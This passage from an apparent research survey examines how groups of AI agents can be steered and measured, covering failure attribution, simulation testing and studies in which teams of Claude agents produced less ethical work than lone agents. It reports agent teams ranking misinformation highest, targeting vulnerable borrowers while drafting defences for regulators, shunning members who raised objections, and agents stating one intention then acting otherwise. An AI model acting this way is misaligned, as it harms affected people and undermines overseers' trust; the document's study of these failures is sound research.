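It is tempting to get around this by counting agents. There are ten in every run, which makes 500 on each side. Suppose that 40 percent of the unsteered agents and 70 percent of the steered ones write in the log. If all 500 were independent, the interval would shrink to 24 to 36 points. But the agents in a run read the same log and copy one another, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians describe this with the within-run correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if agents in the same run are no more alike than agents in different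 runs, and 1 if they always do the same thing. With $N$ agents in runs of $m$ agents each, the number of independent agents that would carry the same information is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{500}{1 + 9 \times 0.5} \approx 91.$$

With 91 instead of 500, the interval is about 16 to 44 points.

Adding agents to each run provides little extra information. If the correlation between agents in a run is 0.5, the run can't carry more information than two independent agents, even if it has 500. The fifty peers usually end up unanimous, so their correlation is close to 1 and each run is worth roughly one independent agent. The safest approach is to compute one score per run and compare the scores. Using ten times as many agents per run costs more and still leaves the experimenter with 50 observations, so getting more evidence requires more runs.

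Runs can also resemble each other. If all 50 runs use the same five programs, an unusually tidy program could raise the score in ten of them. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, handle a similar problem by treating all the records from one task as a block when calculating intervals. A steering test can likewise group its runs by program or question.

### Choosing an outcome measure

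So far the invented test has relied on an executable check, software that counts log entries. Such checks take little computation, give the same result every time and aren't affected by persuasive wording. Some can judge a whole task. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) explains that *τ*-bench, a test of customer-service agents, scores a run by the final state of the database. But a check measures only what its author specified. An agent that writes "made some changes" every round would pass the log test without telling people what it changed.

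A group can also be blamed for a failure it didn't cause if the check or the task is faulty. *Verifying the Verifiers* studies this problem in software engineering tasks. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly on whether the agent or the task was at fault, with a kappa of 0.929 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is the maximum). The best automated judge, which could run the code and the tests, reached 0.833. Weaker judges too often blamed the task when the agent was at fault.

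The experimenter could have another language model judge whether the log entries are useful. Model judges can read far more text than people can, but they make things up and are influenced by how persuasive a text sounds. If a judge misclassifies a tenth of the runs that complied and a tenth of those that didn't, the measured rate will be 42 percent instead of 40 for the unsteered runs and 66 instead of 70 for the steered ones, which cuts the gain from 30 points to 24. Errors that affect only the steered or only the unsteered runs are worse. For example, steered agents may repeat phrases from the reminder, which the judge may mistake for compliance. Removing the reminders from the transcripts and not telling the judge which runs had them helps prevent this.

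Reid and colleagues say that experimenters should check a model judge against a human-scored sample, and again whenever the task, the links between agents or the underlying models change. Repeating a steering test therefore takes more work than it appears to, because every new model or task requires another round of human scoring.

Human ratings are expensive, and people disagree about what happened inside a group. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, asked experts which agent had caused each of 220 failures and at which step. Before the experts discussed the cases, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect) was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. If experts disagree this much, a small change in a human-rated outcome may depend on who did the rating.

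The remaining option is to analyse the messages that agents send each other. Ignored requests and ambiguous instructions can show why a group is hard to steer long before it misses the target. But counting messages that express agreement, an example from Reid and colleagues, doesn't show that the agents are coordinating. Messages that an agent should have sent but didn't are also hard to detect this way. Information-theoretic tests are more rigorous. They measure whether the agents together predict an outcome better than they do separately, but not whether the steerer wanted that outcome.

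Reid and colleagues warn that an agent's account of its own reasoning may be a plausible explanation rather than the real one, and they point to agents that state one intention and then do something else. For the invented test, I would use the software count as the main measure and have people rate a random sample of entries to check for side effects.

### Finding which agent and which step caused a failure

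When 15 of the 50 steered runs miss the target, the steerer will want to know where to intervene next time. Failure attribution tries to find the agent and the step that caused a failure. Researchers usually give a language model the transcript of a failed run and compare its answer with one that people have agreed on. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two usual scores. Step accuracy is how often the model names the right step, and agent accuracy is how often the step it names belongs to the right agent. High agent accuracy is easier to achieve because an agent may act many times in a run.

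Zhang and colleagues introduced this task in 2025 with Who&When, a collection of annotated failures from groups of language-model agents. Their highest accuracy was 53.5 percent for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2 percent for identifying the step. *AgenTracer* found that reasoning models' accuracy at attribution was generally below 10 percent. A small model trained for the task beat much larger ones on Who&When by up to 18.18 percent.

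Part of the difficulty was that the transcripts in Who&When contain what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they were responding to. Chen and colleagues estimated that at least 21 percent of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably attributed from those transcripts. They built a new collection, TraceElephant, that records both. A judge that could search the full record named the right agent in 65.9 percent of cases and the right step in 30.3 percent, compared with about 54 and 17 percent when it had only the agents' outputs. Letting the judge rerun the system from a suspected step raised the full-record figures to 66.7 and 33.3 percent. That gain in step accuracy comes from about seven of the 220 failures, which is too few to establish that rerunning helps.

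In these tests, Chen and colleagues also gave the judge the correct answer to the task. Without the answer, the searching judge scored 59.1 and 26.1 percent. These lower scores are more relevant because a steerer usually won't know the answer in advance. A steerer who relied on this judge to decide which step to redo would pick the wrong one about three times in four.

The correct answer depends on how the decisive step is defined. Who&When defines it as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Chen and colleagues instead look for the point at which the group could no longer recover. Suppose a searcher in the film example reports the wrong birth year and the verifier lets it through. The decisive step is the searcher's under the first definition, because correcting it would have made the answer correct, but the verifier's under the second, because the verifier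 was supposed to catch the mistake. Both answers are useful for deciding where to steer, and a judge's low score may partly reflect answers that fit the other definition.

High scores can also be misleading. To obtain failures with a known cause, *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run and then inserts a mistake, which produced 12,326 failures. In runs by one system, a text-game agent called ALFAgent, the steps after the mistake contain no written reasoning. Xu and Gao showed that a rule that picks the last step with reasoning finds the mistake 99.7 percent of the time. Judges they had trained on these failures scored at least 99.7 percent, but lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers filled in the missing reasoning. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 58.8 percent and lost only about 4 points after the same change. Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, scored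 57.2 percent.

Inserted mistakes may also be easier to recognise than the ones agents make on their own. On another collection, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a simple classifier that looks at the words of one turn at a time. Both found 50.3 percent of the failures overall. The classifier found 65.7 percent of the inserted mistakes and 20 percent of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1 and 54.5 percent. Inserted and natural mistakes can't be compared cleanly here, because all the programming failures in the set were inserted and most of the natural failures came from other tasks. Still, for a steerer dealing with natural failures, the scores on those failures are more useful than the equal overall scores.

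The scoring rule can be just as misleading. In a third collection, where several agents may be at fault, blaming every agent scored 49.2 percent under a rule that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50 percent. When an answer had to name exactly the right agents, blaming every agent scored 1.5 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7 percent.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp raise the more basic objection that reading a finished transcript can't separate a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. In an earlier catalogue of failures they mention, poor verification was common in successful runs too. To show that the verifier caused a failure, someone has to go back to just before it acted, change only that step and let the group continue. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does something close to this. It draws a new version of one step from the same model, reruns what follows and measures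 how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Its author has so far validated it only on artificial examples with a known cause.

A run restored from a saved state can differ from the original if the saved state is incomplete, which is a problem for reruns and for any steering test that starts its arms from a saved state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tools failed at random. They saved the environment at 24 points and continued from each one with a fixed script instead of a language model. Five restored copies agreed with each other at all 24 points, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when tools failed 5 percent of the time and at 20 points when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved state had omitted the position in the random-number sequence that determined which tools failed. When the researchers restored that too, the differences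 disappeared. The final scores were identical throughout, so checking only those would not have revealed the differences. Nobody has measured how much such differences alter the behaviour of real language-model agents.

### From simulation to deployment

All of these tests take place in simulations, and a group that follows its steerer there may not do so in real use. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in four stages, each closer to real-world conditions. An organisation starts with simplified scenarios, then moves to an isolated copy of the working environment with realistic constraints. Next, it runs a small pilot with extra safeguards and human oversight, and finally it deploys the group fully and continues to monitor it. If the results of one stage contradict those of the stage before, the organisation should find out why before going further.

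I would trust the pilot stage least as a measure of steerability. Reid and colleagues note that closer human supervision can hide coordination problems that appear once people supervise less. People who supervise a pilot also correct the agents, and those corrections are an additional steering input. To estimate the effect of the planned input alone, the experimenter has to record every correction and gradually make fewer before the pilot ends.

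Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations that must rely on a simulation multiply its failure rate by a safety factor. If 5 percent of simulated runs fail and the factor is three, the organisation should plan for a 15 percent failure rate. The factor is larger when the simulation matches the real setting less closely. They offer no data for choosing the factor, so the result is a precaution and shouldn't be treated as a prediction.

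Better simulations would reduce the guesswork. In June, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced the funding call mentioned earlier. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the full call, treats the lack of realistic, reproducible test environments as the first major bottleneck, because without them researchers can't easily evaluate or compare other work on groups of agents. It notes progress with simplified games and simulated societies but asks for populations of frontier models that interact over long periods, with realistic tools, memory, economic constraints and means of communication.

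The funders want these environments to handle a realistic number of agents, reproduce how frontier agents behave, and give the same results to different researchers. The environments must also contain any dangerous group behaviour. They should come with an account of when their results apply to real deployments, which current steering experiments mostly lack. The fifty peers choose between two options without tools or memory, and the search team answers short factual questions, so neither experiment is much evidence of how a hundred agents with company email accounts would respond to the same steering.

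Running hundreds of frontier agents many times is expensive, and because of the clustering problem, researchers can't save money by doing one enormous run instead. Schmidt Sciences suggests smaller models trained to imitate frontier agents as one solution. Researchers would have to check that groups of these models behave like groups of frontier agents, because individual preferences didn't predict the group's choice in the word-choice experiment described earlier. A small model could match a frontier agent in every individual test but respond quite differently to steering when fifty copies of it interact.

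## Does a group of well-behaved agents behave well?

The simplest way to steer a group would be to steer each member before the group forms. AI companies already do something like this when they train a model to refuse harmful requests, since every agent that runs on the model starts with the same training. If alignment composes, meaning that a group inherits the good behaviour of its members, the group would not need to be aligned separately. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* by giving the same work to one agent and to a team of agents on the same model. (A different Shen and colleagues built the search team.) Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main results are for its model Claude Opus 4.1.

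### One agent and a team on the same tasks

Ten of the 12 tasks ask for a consultancy proposal. The researchers modelled these tasks on cases of US federal action against companies. In one, a bank earns most from lower-income and minority customers who keep refinancing their loans, and it wants more of this business. In the team, managers, specialists and interns exchange emails, and a communications director writes the proposal. The lone agent gets a list of the same roles and must simulate a discussion among them before it writes. This makes it less likely that a difference between the team and the lone agent comes only from playing the part of a consultant.

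In the other two tasks, the agents write software. A project manager divides the work among coders, who approve one another's code. One program recommends 50 news articles from a collection that contains misinformation. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each task has a business target and a safety target, and no program can meet both.

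Every result received a business score and an ethics score. The researchers ran the software on new data and counted views and misinformation, or costs and missed sepsis cases. A panel of seven language models rated the proposals from 1 to 7. The ethics criteria came from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave, so the ethics score measures how closely results follow the developer's own specification.

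On average, the teams did better than the lone agent on business and worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, the lone agent's ethics score was 2.92 points higher than the team's. Refusals explain some of this gap, because the lone agent refused more often and refusals averaged 6.86 out of 7. When members of a team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. After Shen, Zhu and colleagues removed all refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. On a request to grow a social media business, for example, the lone agent averaged 6.53 and the team 3.41.

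The teams' advantage in business is harder to interpret because proposals lose business points for replacing the client's problem with a more ethical one. A lone agent that turns down the bank's plan and suggests fairer loans therefore scores higher on ethics and lower on business for the same decision, so the scoring creates part of the trade-off.

Model judges might also reward cautious wording, a risk described in the previous section. To check this, the researchers paid people to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which came from a team. The researchers asked them to judge what would happen if a company carried out each proposal, however politely it was written. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 and the lone agents' proposals 0.72. The model judges' averages for the same proposals were 0.42 and 0.85.

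This is good evidence that the gap reflects more than tone. It is weaker evidence of the gap's size, because the researchers chose the 74 proposals to cover the judges' whole range of scores. Only one person rated each proposal, and each rater saw only two or three of the ten scenarios, so a strict rater could make a scenario look worse than it was. The raters weren't ethicists, and their ratings correlated only moderately with the judges' scores, at 0.57, where 1 would mean an identical ranking.

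### How a team loses a constraint

The transcripts suggest two explanations. The first is that dividing up a task can remove a constraint that applies to the whole. A project manager may not repeat the safety target in every assignment, and a coder with a narrow assignment works on what that assignment mentions.

One run of the news task shows this. The lone agent ranked articles by

$$\text{score} = \text{engagement} \times (1 - 0.7 \times \text{misinformation risk}),$$

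which pushes doubtful articles down the list. Misinformation made up 20 percent of its recommendations, which drew 2.7 million views. In the team, one agent wrote documentation with the stated goal of minimising misinformation, while another wrote the ranking code:

$$\text{priority} = 0.7 \times \text{misinformation score} + 0.3 \times \text{confidence}.$$

The program put the highest priorities first, so it favoured the articles it was supposed to avoid. Misinformation made up 88 percent of the list, which drew 4.1 million views. According to Shen, Zhu and colleagues, neither agent could see the other's work.

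The coder may have misunderstood what the list was for, since a list with the most suspicious articles at the top would suit a team of fact-checkers. Readers would get the same misinformation whether or not this was a mistake, but the remedy for a misunderstanding is better coordination, and more ethical training might not prevent it.

The second explanation is that warnings fail to spread. In the bank task, a lone agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed an alternative, which scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team proposed looking for customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000 and selling them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles. Some members had raised ethical concerns, and the team responded by planning documents that would help the bank defend itself to regulators. Its proposal scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business. In other runs, agents ignored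 emails that raised objections and left the senders out of later messages.

Selected transcripts can't show how common such behaviour is. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, a follow-up that shares several authors with the first study, measured it on the sepsis task. Their team had a project manager and eight coders. The finished program had to make decisions about 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of the sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Even a program that never treated a healthy patient would have to treat 27 people to catch 95 percent, at an average cost of

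$$\frac{27 \times 4000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = \$1{,}445.$$

A program that kept to the budget could treat at most 14 patients, so it would miss at least half the sepsis cases.

The researchers had a language model read the transcripts of each run and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. They then used mediation analysis to calculate how much of the gap between lone agents and teams remained after accounting for these behaviours. Across five Claude models, the lone agents' programs caught 24.1 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the teams' programs did. The gap fell to 18.4 points after accounting for testing, 16.8 after adding whether any agent noticed the harm, and 3.9 after adding attempts to fix it, so the three behaviours together account for 84 percent of the gap.

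The coders tended to keep to their own modules even when they saw a problem that a lone agent would have fixed. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when other people are present.

The 84 percent figure is probably too high. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, so it may have been more likely to label attempted fixes in the successful runs, although it had to support each label with a quotation. The experiment also didn't control which teams tested their programs, so a third factor could explain both the testing and the better results. On the news task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

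### Does a better model close the gap?

If the gap came from flaws in Opus 4.1, a better-trained successor might remove it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues repeated their experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 and used a regression to separate two possible effects of the upgrade. The new model might make lone agents and teams more ethical by the same amount, which would leave the gap as it was, or it might help the teams in particular. Ignoring differences between the consultancy scenarios, the regression predicts a score as

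$$\text{score} = \alpha + \beta_1 M + \beta_2 N + \beta_3 M N,$$

where $M$ is 1 for a team and 0 for a lone agent, and $N$ is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. A lone agent on Opus 4.1 scores $\alpha$ and a team scores $\alpha + \beta_1$, so $\beta_1$ is the gap for the older model. With Opus 4.5, the lone agent scores $\alpha + \beta_2$ and the team $\alpha + \beta_1 + \beta_2 + \beta_3$. Subtracting one from the other gives a new gap of $\beta_1 + \beta_3$. If $\beta_3$ is zero, the upgrade hasn't changed the gap, and if it equals $-\beta_1$, the gap has gone.

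The table gives the ethics results on a scale from 0 to 1. The consultancy gap of 0.483 is the same as the 2.92-point gap above, since the original scale spans six points.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 ($\beta_1$) | Change for the lone agent ($\beta_2$) | Extra change for the team ($\beta_3$) | Gap with Opus 4.5 ($\beta_1 + \beta_3$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | +0.066 | +0.438 | −0.045 |
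| News | −0.142 | +0.213 | −0.000 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | +0.024 | +0.147 | −0.007 |

On consultancy and sepsis, the gap nearly disappeared. On the news task, the lone agent and the team both improved by 0.213, so the gap didn't change. The Opus 4.5 team scored 0.071 higher on ethics than a lone agent on Opus 4.1, so someone who cares about the final product may be satisfied with the upgrade. But testing the new model as a lone agent would still have made the team look better than it was.

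The two successes may partly reflect how little room lone agents had to improve. On the sepsis task, lone agents on Opus 4.5 mostly scored close to 1, and those on Opus 4.1 averaged only 0.024 less. An upgrade that made every agent equally cautious would therefore have raised mainly the teams' scores, and this would have appeared in the regression as a special benefit for teams. Lone agents had more room to improve on the consultancy tasks, so this effect explains less of the improvement there.

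The teams' business advantage over a single agent also shrank, from 0.550 to 0.062 on consultancy and from 0.163 to 0.013 on sepsis, so the better-behaved teams gave their owner little reason to prefer them. The averages don't show that some Opus 4.5 teams still produced proposals with very low ethics scores on two consultancy tasks, one about an auto plant and one about an election campaign.

Results from newer models make it doubtful that upgrades will steadily close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with teams on Opus 4.1 and four newer Claude models, running each combination about 30 times.

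| Model | Team minus lone agent on sepsis (percentage points) | Team minus lone agent on news (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | about −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on sepsis and the smallest on news, so testing its teams only on news would have missed the sepsis result. Opus 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with teams that matched lone agents on sepsis but not on news. On consultancy, the follow-up again found a clear gap for Opus 4.1, some gaps for Opus 4.7, and smaller ones for the other models.

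The two studies aren't directly comparable because they organised their software teams differently. Coders approved one another's work in the first study but had no direct contact in the second. Opus 4.1 had a gap of about 15 points on sepsis in the first study and about 5 in the second, so team design may matter as much as model version.

The gaps also may not all show bad behaviour. The sepsis instructions contradict themselves, so a team that misses half the patients may have given priority to the budget. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the lone agent's choice as the standard because that agent knows the whole task, and most people would probably agree with its choice where lives are at stake. Still, these tasks directly show only that a team resolves a conflict differently from a lone agent. The researchers chose tasks where such a conflict was certain to arise, so the results don't show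 how often teams behave worse in ordinary work.

The gap between lone agents and teams may not extend to models from other companies. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found large gaps for Claude Sonnet 4 but no consistent gap for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, which left little room for a team to do worse. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails or format them correctly, so its teams barely functioned. Since OpenAI didn't train these models on Claude's constitution, the researchers also graded them against OpenAI's published specification. Lone agents then did better than teams in some scenarios, such as the bank task, but not in others. It isn't known whether OpenAI trained the two models to follow that specification, so the comparison with Claude remains uncertain.

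### A safety instruction in sixteen languages

Steering every member can also mean giving each one the same safety instruction. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) claims that this can make a group worse. ("Iatrogenesis" is harm caused by medical treatment.) In the simulations, ten agents live in a residential facility under an authority figure. Over 15 turns, events escalate from minor friction to sexual coercion and the punishment of anyone who resists. Fukui gives none, some or all of the agents a short instruction to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people. Fukui ran 1,584 simulations in 16 languages, all but 80 with Llama 3.3 70B.

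To measure how badly a group behaved, Fukui used software that counts keywords and punctuation, and combined the counts into a collective pathology index:

$$\text{CPI} = z(\text{private thoughts}) + z(\text{sexual content}) - z(\text{protective speech}).$$

Here $z$ is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. Private thoughts are remarks that an agent puts in brackets or between asterisks.

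In English, the average index fell from 1.27 when no agent had the instruction to −1.22 when all ten had it. In Japanese, it rose from −0.52 to 1.00, which Fukui calls alignment backfire. The proposed reason is that agents offered different kinds of protection in the two languages. About 89 percent of the protective remarks in Japanese appealed to group harmony ("let's support each other"), which does little for someone the group is coercing. In English, only 41 percent did, and agents more often defended a particular person or suggested a change of procedure.

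That explanation is plausible, but the index doesn't show that the Japanese groups did more harm. In the 16-language study, the instruction lowered the index in eight languages and raised it in the other eight. Only private thoughts, which agents write in brackets, changed in clearly different ways in the two sets, but sexual content and protective speech have more to do with harm. An agent that writes more private thoughts may be withdrawing from the group, as Fukui believes, or hesitating before it refuses.

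The statistical evidence is also weaker than the headline result suggests. The reversal in Japanese came from an exploratory study that Fukui hadn't registered in advance, with 15 runs for each condition, and the effect's confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 1.92 standard deviations. When Fukui added groups in which only some agents had the instruction, the average rise across the eight "backfire" languages was too small to distinguish from zero. There is therefore better evidence that the instruction failed to lower the index in some languages than that it made the groups worse.

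Fukui also reports that the instruction increased "dissociation", a gap between what agents say and what they do, in 15 of the 16 languages. The dissociation index adds private thoughts to protective speech and subtracts sexual content. If the instruction worked exactly as intended, so that protective speech rose by one standard deviation, sexual content fell by one, and private thoughts stayed the same, the pathology index would fall by 2 but the dissociation index would rise by 2. Because the dissociation index rises even when the instruction works, a rise can't show that the success was superficial.

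Surface measures can make an instruction look more effective than it was. In another study, Fukui told agents in Japanese groups to address one another as individuals. The ratio of group words to individual words fell from about 310:1 to about 43:1, so by that measure the instruction worked. But appeals to harmony fell only from 89 to 85.8 percent of protective remarks. The agents had mostly added people's names to the same sort of statement.

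The Japanese result did not replicate with GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. The index fell slightly for both models in Japanese, but neither change was statistically significant. It also fell for both in English, though clearly only for GPT-4o-mini. Before the experiment, Fukui had decided to count agents as responding to the instruction only if it raised protective speech by more than 20 percent. It didn't for either model in either language. The backfire may be specific to Llama, or the other two models may have largely ignored the instruction.

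Even the effect of language is uncertain. Every group received the safety instruction in English, so the Japanese agents had to apply an English instruction to a Japanese conversation, and no native speakers checked the translated materials. Repeating the experiment with the instruction in Japanese would show whether the mixture of languages caused the result. Many companies write instructions in English for agents that work in other languages, so they have reason to test their groups in the languages the agents will use.

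### Better members or a better organisation?

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, argue that developers should judge the whole system, because its members can each act reasonably and still produce a bad result. In one of their examples, several self-driving vehicles receive a warning to slow down because of road conditions, and each interprets it differently, so they all follow the warning but don't agree on a speed. The order in which agents act can matter too. The group may settle on a different plan if agent A proposes one first than if agent B does, and no test of A or B alone would reveal this.

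Hu and colleagues therefore want people to be responsible for the system at every stage. Regulators would set limits during design, experts would build in checks on agreement and uncertainty, evaluators would assess the system in use, and people and AI moderators would jointly monitor it afterwards. They also want mathematical guarantees of how far a group can drift from the facts. They acknowledge the objection that large language models are too complex to verify formally, but reply that a verifier could instead check a few critical steps in a debate between agents. They report no experiment with this framework, so their case for the solution is weaker than their case that the problem exists.

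Srinivasan and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence in a follow-up that kept the same models but changed how the teams worked. In one version of the sepsis task, they told every coder to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system. This directly tested whether steering every member is enough to steer the group, and it didn't reliably close the gap. Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably close it either, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

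The teams did best when the project manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one coder in charge of meeting them, with permission to change any file. With this arrangement, teams of every model scored in the range of lone agents on the sepsis task. On the news task, they came within a few points of lone agents, except for the Opus 4.6 teams, which remained 8 points behind. The individual agents were no better than before, so the improvement must have come from how the teams divided knowledge and authority.

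Other results show that the members matter, even if good members aren't enough. Opus 4.5 nearly closed two of the three gaps in the first study without any change to the teams. In the same study, Shen, Zhu and colleagues sampled 90 consultancy teams with different sizes, roles and lines of communication, and told some of the agents to ignore ethics. Proposals were more ethical when a larger share of the agents lacked that instruction, but the structure of the team made little difference. A good enough coding agent might also test the whole program without being put in charge.

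Srinivasan and colleagues point out that such initiative can itself cause harm, and that keeping to an assignment is usually sensible. A coding agent that rewrites everyone's files is useful if the team has chosen it as safety lead, but eight agents doing so at once would be disruptive or worse. Whether a member behaves well therefore depends partly on what the others are doing and who has authority, which a test of one agent can't include.

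None of these experiments isolates the effect of better alignment. Opus 4.5 differs from Opus 4.1 in many ways besides its values, and Mythos Preview, which showed the large sepsis gap, is more capable but not necessarily better aligned. A fairer test would give one copy of a model extra safety training on solo tasks, give another copy the same amount of training in teams, and compare teams built from each. If solo training were enough, both teams should do equally well on new team tasks.

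Even if training in teams worked, the developer would have to observe and correct groups to do it, which is much of what Hu and colleagues ask for. The training might also fail to carry over to populations of peers, where conformity can lead agents to an option they wouldn't choose on their own, as happened with the fifty peers.

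## Can prompts, roles and changes inside the model direct a group?

In the sepsis task, telling every coder to take responsibility for the whole system did not reliably improve the team. Prompt wording can still change how agents work together. Riedl (2025) tested this in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* with a guessing game in which the agents can't talk to each other.

### A guessing game

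Ten agents, all running on GPT-4.1, each pick a whole number from 0 to 50. Their guesses have to add up to a hidden number. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see each other's guesses or know how many agents are playing.

Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to a hidden number, 87. A sensible strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time. If all ten agents use it, they each guess 25 (a total of 250, too high), then 12 (120, too high), 6 (60, too low), 9 (90, too high) and 8 (80, too low). They are then stuck, because no whole number lies between 8 and 9. To reach 87, seven agents have to guess 9 and three have to guess 8, but they have no way to arrange who does which. Identical agents that follow binary search mechanically can generally win only when the hidden number is a multiple of the group's size.

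Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt gave the rules and recommended binary search. The persona prompt added a short biography, such as that of a Serbian quantum engineer who mentors refugee youth. The third prompt kept the persona and told each agent to consider what the others might guess, what roles they might be playing, and how to complement them. Riedl calls this the theory-of-mind condition, after the psychological term for reasoning about other minds. No group received that instruction without personas, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it would work alone.

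### Measuring coordination in bits

A group can hit the number by luck, so Riedl also measured how well the agents' guesses in one round predict the group's error in the next. The measure builds on mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ in bits, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is what remains once $X$ is known. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, so a reliable report of the result carries one bit of information about it, and an unrelated fact carries none. Riedl takes $X$ from one round and $Y$ from the next, so the measure is a time-delayed mutual information. It shows that the guesses predict what follows, but doesn't show that they cause it.

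With two agents, it also matters which of them holds the information. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain how to split the total into four parts:

$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}.$$

Redundant information is available from either agent, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. Agent 1 alone provides $I(X_1;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1$, and the same holds for agent 2. Together, the agents provide the sum of all four terms. These three equations have four unknowns, so researchers need another rule. A common one sets the redundancy to the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$.

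Suppose two agents each guess low or high with equal probability, and the group hits its target in the next round only if their guesses differed. Logicians call this relationship exclusive or.

| Agent 1 now | Agent 2 now | Group in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Misses |
| Low | High | Hits |
| High | Low | Hits |
| High | High | Misses |

Someone who sees only that agent 1 guessed high still gives the group a 50 percent chance, so agent 1's guess alone provides 0 bits about the outcome, and the same is true of agent 2's. Someone who sees both guesses knows the outcome, so together they provide 1 bit. Redundancy is the smaller of the two single-agent values, which is 0. Each agent's unique information is also 0, so the whole bit is synergy. If the two agents instead always made the same guess, and that guess decided the outcome, the whole bit would be redundant.

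The number of parts grows so quickly that a full split is impractical for six or more agents. Riedl therefore calculated synergy for every pair in a group and took the median. The target for each pair was the two agents' own next guesses. A separate measure takes three agents at a time and asks how well they predict the group's next error, $V$:

$$I_3 = I(X_{i,t}, X_{j,t}, X_{k,t};\, V_{t+1}).$$

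The pairwise synergy score can be positive even when agents don't interact. Suppose two agents ignore each other, and each repeats its own last guess, low or high. Each agent's guess provides 1 bit about the pair's next guesses, and the two together provide 2 bits. The rule above counts 1 bit as redundant, which leaves 1 bit of "synergy". The redundancy measure in Riedl's main analysis gives the same result. A positive score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of agents that don't coordinate. Riedl made this comparison by shuffling the data and, in a stricter test, by removing whatever simulated agents following binary search would have produced.

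### What the prompts changed

The prompts made no significant difference to how often GPT-4.1 groups found the number, but they changed how the agents behaved. Riedl looked for groups in which some agents consistently guessed higher than others or adjusted at different speeds. Such differences were more common with personas than with the plain prompt, and more common still in the theory-of-mind condition.

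Those differences alone did not make the agents' guesses useful for predicting the group's result. After correction, $I_3$ was indistinguishable from zero with the plain and persona prompts. It was clearly positive in the theory-of-mind condition, where three agents' guesses helped predict the group's next error. The three guesses together predicted that error no better than the best pair of them, so the agents seem to have aligned with the overall feedback rather than worked out an elaborate division of labour.

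The evidence on synergy is weaker. The pairwise test found significant synergy in 37 percent of plain groups, 44 percent of persona groups and only 18 percent of theory-of-mind groups. A check that sorted guesses into three levels instead of two gave opposite results depending on the correction. Only the theory-of-mind groups showed synergy when compared with the simulated binary searchers, but they were the only groups that didn't when Riedl removed simple time trends instead. Riedl reasonably considers the comparison with binary searchers the better test, but a finding that reverses with the correction is weak evidence that the prompt created synergy.

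Riedl drew each group's ten personas from a set of 20, and neither any particular persona nor the variety within a group predicted success. Personas seem to have worked here by making identical models behave differently from one another. A steerer could use them when a group's agents all act alike, but this experiment doesn't show how to choose an outcome by choosing personas.

Riedl repeated the game with four other models, running about 100 groups for each prompt.

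| Model | Success with plain prompt | With personas | With personas and theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

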